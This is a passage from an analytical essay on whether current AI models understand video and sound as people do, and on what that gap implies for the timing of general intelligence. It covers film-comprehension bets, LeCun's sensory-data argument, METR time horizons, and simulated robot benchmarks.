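The first of these is easy to accept. Paritosh and Marcus cite research that treats comprehension as many distinct skills, and even the kitchen clip requires several. A summary without spoilers also requires the system to judge what someone who hasn't seen the film should not find out yet.

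The second is much weaker. A system can't rely on reviews or plot summaries of a new film, but it can get much of the story from the dialogue. In the tests on old Hollywood films, Gemini 3 Flash improved about 62% as much with a transcript as with the whole film. The terms of the bet forbid reviews but don't mention subtitles or scripts, so a system that only read the dialogue might pass unless the judges objected.

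The third is doubtful because filmmakers want audiences to understand their films. A director shooting the kitchen scene would probably cut to the smoking pan, show a close-up of Owen's phone and add ominous music. A model could learn such conventions from thousands of films and still miss the haze in footage from a fixed camera. Success with mainstream films would be limited evidence that a model could understand what was happening in somebody's house.

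Failure to understand a film can also be misleading evidence about general intelligence. Paritosh and Marcus find it hard to imagine an adequate general AI that comprehends less than an average person. But their idea of comprehension also covers text, radio and photographs, and someone may do well with those and badly with films. A blind viewer may miss a twist that appears only in the picture, but nobody would call that viewer unintelligent. Similarly, a model that receives only a few hundred frames of a two-hour film may miss a twist because the frames that show it were left out.

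Bayes' rule shows how much these problems matter. If a general system passes with probability g and a narrow one with probability n, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is general by g/n, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − g)/(1 − n). The table starts from a 20% chance that a system is general and uses pass rates invented for illustration.

| Version of the test | General system passes | Narrow system passes | Chance it is general after a pass | Chance it is general after a failure |
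|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film, subtitles allowed | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Full film, no shortcuts | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Too few frames, no shortcuts | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |

Passing a film test is weak evidence of general intelligence if the model has subtitles, because many narrow systems would pass too, and failing is weak evidence against it if the model sees so few frames that many general systems would also fail.

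### Who decides what happened in a film

Viewers who know a film well can still disagree about it. In the comments under Marcus and Brundage's announcement, one reader described a long discussion about how much of a Nazi sympathiser the Baroness in *The Sound of Music* is meant to be. Several people had seen the film more than five times and still couldn't say. The same reader said many viewers are unsure whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Another reader was sure that he does, because he checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves her house, and added that an AI that missed this is "certainly not AGI".

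One of the two bettors replied that a great answer to an ambiguous question would be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. This is sensible, and it would test something that most video benchmarks leave out, but someone has to decide which questions are ambiguous before reading the system's answers. Otherwise a judge could credit one system for answering "hard to say" and treat the same answer from another as ignorance.

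Neither the letter nor the bet gives a figure for how many people would pass. Both treat following a film as something ordinary adults can do. That is surely true for a conversation after the cinema, but it may not be true for an exam. Even the researchers who answered questions about the old Hollywood films got only 82% right. Someone with that accuracy who made independent errors would have about a 2% chance (0.82²⁰) of getting 20 such questions all right. Even at 95% accuracy the chance would be only 36%, so a judge who failed a model for one mistake would have to fail most people too.

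Laughter is even harder to score, because people laugh at different things and laugh more when others are laughing. A model that listed the moments when most of a test audience laughed would score well, but some normal viewers would laugh at different moments.

The terms leave all this to a panel of judges whom both bettors accept. They set no rule on repeated attempts, and another commenter pointed out that a developer could try many times and present the one success. The panel may also count a task as done if nobody has attempted it but it is technically feasible, within a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges might therefore have to rule on the film task without having seen any system try it.

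### Failures that soon disappeared

Critics of Marcus say that the weaknesses he identifies tend to disappear within a year or two. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in 2022 in *My Bet*. He took nine prompts on which Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing in 2020 and tried them on an improved version of GPT-3. By his count, it got between five and seven right. He also gave it six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it at 4.5 out of six. He tried similar prompts as well, to check that OpenAI had not just added the answers to Marcus's examples. But he stressed that none of this proved Marcus wrong about what such models ultimately lack.

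Marcus replied that the models still had no real understanding of the world. He offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he disagreed about what the failures would show. Each model had been better than the last, and he saw no reason the improvement had to stop below human level. He tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Small children do worse than adults without lacking a special part of the brain, so in his view a low score didn't show that GPT-3 lacked an essential ingredient.

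The argument resumed in 2025 over a different bet. In 2022 Alexander had bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw three out of five complicated prompts, such as a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o managed all five. He presents this as another case in which better pattern-matching achieved what sceptics said would require real understanding, but admits that GPT-4o still failed on a harder prompt with a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven.

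In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but denied that success on five prompts showed a general ability to combine parts into a scene. The prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a five-legged dog, and the model failed four times in a row.

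Both men can be right, since individual failures can disappear while new ones of the same kind remain easy to find. The important measure is how long it takes to find a new failure. If a model fails on a fraction q of fresh questions, someone trying them at random needs 1/q attempts on average to find one. Marcus suggested much the same measure. He found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, predicted that finding them would still be easy at the end of 2027, and said that it would be much harder with real AGI.

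By this measure, the answer in late 2026 depends on the kind of question. GPT-6 Astra fails about half the questions about everyday scenes in Humanity's Sixth Sense, while people fail about one in 14. GPT-6 Astra's successor fails about one in 45 of the elementary prompts in Humanity's First Exam. The first result fits Marcus's claim that failures remain easy to find, and the second fits Alexander's expectation of rapid improvement.

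The prompts from 2020 to 2022 were text and the $100 bet was about making pictures, so none of these exchanges tested whether a model can watch a film. A model may recognise a one-armed man in a photograph but fail to draw one, or draw a perfect raven but overlook smoke in a kitchen. Marcus did note that GPT-4o misread its own drawings, which is a failure of recognition, but this involved single images rather than video. Models have overcome earlier failures, which is a reason to expect progress on video but doesn't show that they have mastered it.

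Marcus said in 2025 that his 2014 challenge was still unsolved. That is literally true, because no model can answer questions about any arbitrary video as well as people can. But "any arbitrary" is a very demanding condition, since few people could answer questions about a lecture on algebraic geometry or a drama in a language they don't speak.

### Where the film task stands

The bet runs until the end of 2027, and its page showed no ruling in June 2026. Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that he was correct and thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. Taylor's assessment was not based on a formal test.

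VideoOdyssey and the tests on old Hollywood films come closest to a trial. Models did much worse than people on both, but none of those models is among the strongest of late 2026, and neither test covers laughter or summaries without spoilers. The budget in the bet would also pay for far more processing than ordinary benchmark runs use. A team could cut the film into short pieces, run each through the model several times at a high frame rate, and have the model check its account against the original.

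A leading model with a full soundtrack could probably give a decent outline of a mainstream film today, but it would be less likely to notice every important detail that is only shown visually. Whether it passed might therefore depend on how strict the panel was, which is a good reason to agree on the scoring in advance.

### A fairer version

A fair test would use several films with original stories that nobody outside the production has seen. With a sequel or an adaptation, a model could guess much of the plot from earlier material. The model would have no access to the web, and a blind control would get only the title, the genre and whatever the studio had already published. Studios would need assurances that their films wouldn't leak or end up in training data.

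People who had watched the films would write the questions, perhaps using Paritosh and Marcus's game. Having a model write them would be cheaper, but *Movie Facts and Fibs* criticises model-written questions as easier for models to answer. Test-takers would answer in their own words. Before anyone took the test, the writers would list the facts each answer must contain and mark the questions the film does not settle. Graders would deduct points for invented events and would not know which answers came from people.

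The model would receive the film's original sound, without subtitles or a transcript, and enough frames to catch brief actions. If it could return to earlier scenes, the human viewers it is compared with should be able to do the same. Those viewers should be ordinary cinemagoers, not professional annotators. To pass, the model should have to match the typical viewer's score separately on plot, motives, visual details and humour.

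A second group of viewers would get only the dialogue, and so would the model in a separate run. Suppose people score 88% with the film and 55% with the dialogue, while the model scores 80% and 70%. The model is 8 points behind people on the film, but watching it adds 10 points for the model and 33 for people. Part of that difference could arise because the model scored higher on the dialogue and had less room to improve. The graders should therefore also report scores on the questions that most dialogue-only viewers got wrong.

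The developer would have to report every attempt. With ten films and 20 questions on each, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the questions were independent. The real margin would be larger, because a model that misunderstands the first act of a film will probably get several later questions wrong.

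## What the gap implies about how soon general intelligence could come

Some people conclude from the failures described so far that general intelligence must be a long way off. To get from the failures to that conclusion, they need four premises:

1. Models understand video and sound much less well than people do.
2. They do so because they lack some general ability, and not because of poor input or thin training data.
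3. General intelligence requires that ability.
4. Developers won't supply it soon.

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is only 41% (0.8⁴). The other 59% includes the possibility that AGI is late for reasons unrelated to video, such as weak long-term memory, so it is not the chance that AGI arrives soon.

### Is the gap real?

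The best evidence against the first premise is that Gemini 3 Flash matched people's score on MMOU. But that test is multiple choice, with very long options. When people and models write their own answers about everyday scenes, the best models still score almost 40 points lower than people. Guo and colleagues did not use model failures to select those questions.

The gap also affects office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents (models that carry out a task in many steps) on long computer tasks. The agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough. But on time-sensitive tasks, they acted so long after looking at the screen that it had already changed. In a video-editing task, they worked from still frames and lost track of the timeline's structure and the timing of the transitions. The size of the gap varies a lot between tests, but the first premise holds.

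### LeCun's argument from a child's eyes

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, offers the best-known argument for the second premise. He made it in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He estimated that a large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of text, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow through the optic nerve at roughly 20 megabytes a second. That makes

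16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

which he rounded to 10¹⁵, or fifty times the text. He concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that a system trained on words can't acquire it.

In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through sight, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His figure for text was five times higher than before and his figure for the child was ten times lower, so the ratio of the child's data to the text fell from 50 to about 1. His conclusion stayed the same, so it can't depend much on the ratio.

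Other estimates of the flow of visual information are far lower. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's intrinsic activity, describes how the visual system compresses what the eye receives. The table applies the paper's rates and LeCun's to the same 16,000 hours.

| Where the flow is measured | Bits per second | Bytes in four years | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina | 10¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,600 times as much |
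| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times as much |
| Vision, implied by LeCun in 2026 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 5 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 10⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹² | about a third |
| Reaching the visual cortex's input layer | 10⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | about 1/280 |

In 2024 LeCun spoke of the information that reaches the visual cortex, which is 72 gigabytes by the estimate in the last row. The estimates differ by a factor of a million, so the child may have received far more data than the model or far less, depending on where one measures.

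Bytes are also a poor measure of information. In the kitchen clip, about half a minute passes between the first haze and the alarm, which is 600 million bytes of vision at LeCun's 2024 rate. The sentence "The smoke set off the alarm" takes 27 bytes and contains most of what matters. Fridman raised this objection on the podcast, noting that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and imagine, and that the world is much richer than words can express. That is fair, since the sentence omits how the haze spread and how fast. But whether those details are worth learning from depends on the task, not on how many bytes they take up.

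People blind from birth are a more serious problem for the argument, because they receive none of this flow and are as intelligent as anyone else. A commenter under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on why AI needs so much more data than people do, makes this point against explanations based on abundant sensory data. The commenter adds that a fair comparison would include blind and deafblind people, and would count the images leading models train on as well as the text.

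V-JEPA 2, which Meta built while LeCun worked there, trained on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If the amount of visual data were what mattered, it should understand the physical world better than the child does. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* tested the importance of volume more directly by training a model of the same family on footage that partly captures what one child saw. This model used only 0.01% of the usual amount of data, yet it performed comparably to models trained on the full amount. Leading models do badly at intuitive physics, so all of these models may have done equally badly. Neither a huge volume of video nor footage from a child's point of view was enough to teach them intuitive physics.

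These objections don't refute a weaker version of LeCun's claim. He said on the podcast that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. Blind people are not a counterexample to this version, because they touch things, move around and learn what happens when they act. But this version gives video no special role, and a model that learns the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them already has some grounding of this kind.

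The puzzle underlying the argument is how children learn so much from so little. Frank (2023) notes that language models receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as children do. Sensory experience, which lets children link words to what they perceive, is one of several possible explanations he gives. Others include concepts that children already have and the social, interactive nature of what they hear.

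### Ordinary faults

The alternative to the second premise is that models fail because of weak encoders, too few frames and the wrong training data. Several earlier results support this explanation. Claude Opus 5 gained 20 points on everyday questions when it could enlarge pictures and extract frames, with no change to the model. GPT-4o could identify more than half of the words and objects hidden in moving dots once other software had traced the motion.

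In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had assumed that robots would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone by adding more video demonstrations. At least for those tasks, more data made up for the lack of a sense of force. However, this method takes hundreds of demonstrations per task, so robots acquire skills one at a time.

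Guo and colleagues disagree, describing intuitive visual reasoning as a distinct dimension of intelligence that doesn't emerge when a model simply spends more computation on an answer. But their breakdown of errors seems to fit several separate weaknesses better than a single missing ability, although the error labels are uncertain. Errors about size and fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about what an object could be used for. Errors about the direction something was facing caused 42% of the failures on questions about what would happen next, and errors about hidden quantities caused 44% of those on questions about things out of sight.

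There may be no sharp line between a missing ability and a missing part. *Agentic Video Understanding* (2026), a survey of agents that search and re-examine video, proposes giving them an explicit record of events in time. An agent could use the record to query what it had observed, trace the evidence for a belief, revise the belief, and decide whether to look again, wait or answer. Current systems split these functions across separate modules, and the survey lists joining them as an open problem. If someone built such a record and it worked, a sceptic could say that it had supplied the missing ability, while an optimist could describe the same result as fixing an ordinary fault.

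The second premise is therefore the weakest of the four as a claim about what intelligence is. It matters mainly as a claim about how hard the gap will be to close, because a deep fault would presumably take longer to fix than a shallow one.

### The definition decides what is required

Suppose AGI means matching good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Film editors, speech therapists and interpreters all depend on watching or listening, and a system that falls short in even one of these jobs would not be AGI. By this standard the third premise is plainly true, even if the failure has a mundane cause such as a low frame rate.

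OpenAI's definition of general intelligence covers most, but not all, economically valuable work. Business Standard points out that it requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without constant direction. A system could meet it without being able to edit films, but many jobs that people don't think of as audiovisual still involve watching and listening. A manager, for example, has to notice when a colleague says "fine" but means the opposite.

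A third standard, the automation of software and AI research, may not require understanding video and sound. That work consists mostly of text and code, where models are strongest.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has compared their progress in different kinds of work. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made this comparison using nine existing benchmarks and supplementary data.

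| Domain | Time horizon | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Calculated separately | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | Not calculated |

Video has no value because the method needs longer tasks to be harder. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

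P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(β·log₂(t/h))).

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and β is how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If we ignore guessing, each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR treats a horizon as meaningless if that factor is below 1.28 for most models.

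On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Assuming typical lengths of one minute and 45 minutes, the odds of failure rose by only about 15% each time video length doubled. Extending that trend, METR found that the model's accuracy would not drop below 50% until videos exceeded 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. This does not mean that a model from 2024 could do 17 hours of skilled work.

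Video length matters so little because a person with a video player can skip to the relevant part, and questions about longer videos don't usually require more steps. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a question needs. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, a drop that could be due to chance.

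METR has since updated its software measurements but not this 2025 comparison, which its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still cites for other domains. The page's log runs to May 2026, by which time the software tasks were too short to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and can't be scored automatically.

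According to the page, METR would not count finding one passage in ten million words as a long task, because the search is easy to split among many readers. Finding the scene in which Owen hides the letter is easy to split in the same way. Working out what Ruth knows when she sells the desk an hour later is harder to split, because each scene changes the meaning of the next. A useful time horizon for video would need tasks like the second, with measurements of how long they take people.

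### The text-and-code route

If AI automated AI research, it could work on improving its own perception. On this view, the kitchen clip is one of the problems a research system will solve later, rather than an obstacle to general intelligence.

LeCun rejects this route. In remarks to Wired quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he agrees that language models are becoming very good at code but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He has a stake in being right, because he left Meta in November 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for AMI, a company that is building an alternative. Companies that sell coding models have the opposite interest.

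His objection doesn't address what happens if good code speeds up research on perception. A simple calculation shows how much that could help. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of improving video models, such as writing code and running training, at 20 times the human speed. People still do the other 10%, such as watching footage and agreeing on what happened in it. The whole process then runs

1/(0.10 + 0.90/20) ≈ 6.9

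times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not push the total above ten. The share that people must do by watching therefore matters more than how fast the machines write code, and Tang and colleagues' complaint about scarce audiovisual reasoning data suggests that this share is not negligible. It would slow the route without blocking it.

Two people could agree on this whole sequence of events and still give different dates for AGI. One would date it to when AI automates research, and the other to when a model can also follow the kitchen clip.

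### How soon the ability could come

Recent rates of improvement are the best argument against the fourth premise. The odds of a right answer on the everyday questions rose by a factor of 1.4 from the first Claude Opus model to the second, and by 1.8 from the second to the third. At those rates, Claude Opus models would reach the human score five to eight releases after Claude Opus 5.5. However, three models are little evidence for a forecast, and GPT-6 Sol did not clearly improve on its predecessor.

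Computer use shows that a lagging visual skill can catch up. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why capable models had automated so little work, noted that the best systems scored a little over 40% on the original OSWorld tasks, while people scored about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds. METR couldn't tell in 2025 whether computer use would catch up or stagnate. According to Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are much longer, and took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for its predecessor. Models can learn more easily from screens than from kitchens, because software can often check whether a task succeeded. Even so, this progress weakens any claim that visual skills inherently improve slowly.

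The main reason for caution is that once models saturate a test, its successor tends to reveal new gaps, as happened with Video-MME. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across AI, with tests meant to last for years saturating within months.

This pattern is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because new tests often overrepresent questions that models answer poorly. A new gap shows that failures exist but not that they are common. In the other direction, METR suspects that researchers choose benchmarks in areas where they expect progress within months, which would make AI in general seem to improve faster than it does. METR also expects AI to find benchmark tasks easier than real ones, because benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score and therefore easy to train on.

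### The "AGI era"

Besides citing trends, some optimists suggest that AGI may already have arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim to have reached AGI.

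There are good reasons to take the remark seriously. On ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, the model used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. It also completed 74.8% of robot-control tasks in a simulation run by Nvidia, without any fine-tuning on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia did not test that model in the same session. One would expect a generally competent system to beat specialised models at some tasks outside its main training.

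OpenAI's researchers began 2026 expecting to build robots on video models such as its own Sora. The company says they then found that general models worked directly, so it folded its separate robotics team into the groups that develop and apply general models. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, so the move may not reflect only what its researchers believe.

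Critics reply that a model with such uneven results isn't general. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and fell in the rankings on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reports that Astra had a 41.4% success rate on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows.

The robot results are uneven too. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the model briefly topped RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that it did very well on tasks that require knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and badly on tasks that require precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. The model might not have ranked first if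 the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

Cost and speed are also limits. In Nvidia's test, the more successful setup cost about $36 for each completed task. A cheaper setup succeeded 66.3% of the time but took almost 19 seconds for each decision. At that speed, it could make one decision between the first haze in Ruth's kitchen and the alarm.

The critics are right that a system with uneven abilities isn't general in the sense of doing everything about as well as a person. But people's abilities are uneven too, and OpenAI's definition only requires a system to do most valuable work. By that definition, Brockman's remark was premature, but his date could still turn out to be roughly right.

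### A robot in a simulated house

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test, published by Artificial Analysis in November 2026, that bears on whether poor perception holds back practical work. Nine models each controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models wrote code to direct it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs for each of ten household and industrial tasks, and then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting.

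| Model | Mean score out of 100, with partial credit |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages in their way. None got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. The models consistently struggled with grasping. Every time a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

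These results suggest the models could see well enough to get around a room but couldn't control the hands. Scores on everyday scenes were also a poor guide to scores on this test. Claude Opus 5.5 is about ten points behind GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on Humanity's Sixth Sense but slightly ahead of both on this one. GPT-6.1 Sol does about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on the scenes but 15 points worse with the robot.

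A separate experiment by Robocurve supports the same interpretation. Robocurve changed only the software through which GPT-6 Astra controlled physical robot arms, letting the model adjust speeds and send several commands at once. The model then stood three bottles upright in ten out of ten attempts, up from five out of ten, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

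Poor perception could still explain some of the failures, however. To grasp a plate, a model must judge its distance, its size and whether the fingers will fit around it, and models are bad at making those judgements from photographs. The test doesn't show how many grasps failed because the model misjudged the plate and how many because it misdirected the hand. Running it again with the exact position of every object supplied as text would separate the two. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) varied the controls instead, giving models several ways to command a robot, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. If a model succeeds with abstract commands and fails with motor commands in the same scene, perception is unlikely to be the problem.

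The 25-point rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months apart, supports the optimists' view that general intelligence could come soon. But most people assume a generally intelligent machine with a body could do tasks like laundry, so the empty washing machine is evidence for the sceptics.

### What would change each side's estimate

A sceptic should expect AGI sooner if the gap closes on a fixed test without special training for it. The everyday questions could be that test, provided they stay out of the training data. If two more Claude Opus releases improve at the earlier rates, the second should score between 62% and 73%. A sceptic should also expect AGI sooner if better encoders and more frames alone closed most of the gap, since that would be strong evidence against the view that models lack a general ability. Those who rely on LeCun's argument should reconsider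 it if a model acquired physical common sense mainly from text and code.

An optimist should expect AGI later if models kept improving at mathematics and coding through several releases while the everyday score stayed below 55%. There would be a stronger reason to expect a delay if models still misjudged scenes that they received as full written descriptions, because better perception of video and sound would not fix that. A research system that sped up work on language models but not work on video would also suggest a later date.

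Both sides would learn most from a test whose questions were not chosen for difficulty. Researchers could record a few hundred random hours in homes and workplaces, write questions before trying any model on them, and repeat the exercise every six months with new recordings. The models' error rate would show how common the failures are. If the rate halved every six months, a model that started at 40% would reach people's 7% error rate on the everyday questions in about 15 months. If the rate fell by a tenth every six months, the same improvement would take more than eight years.
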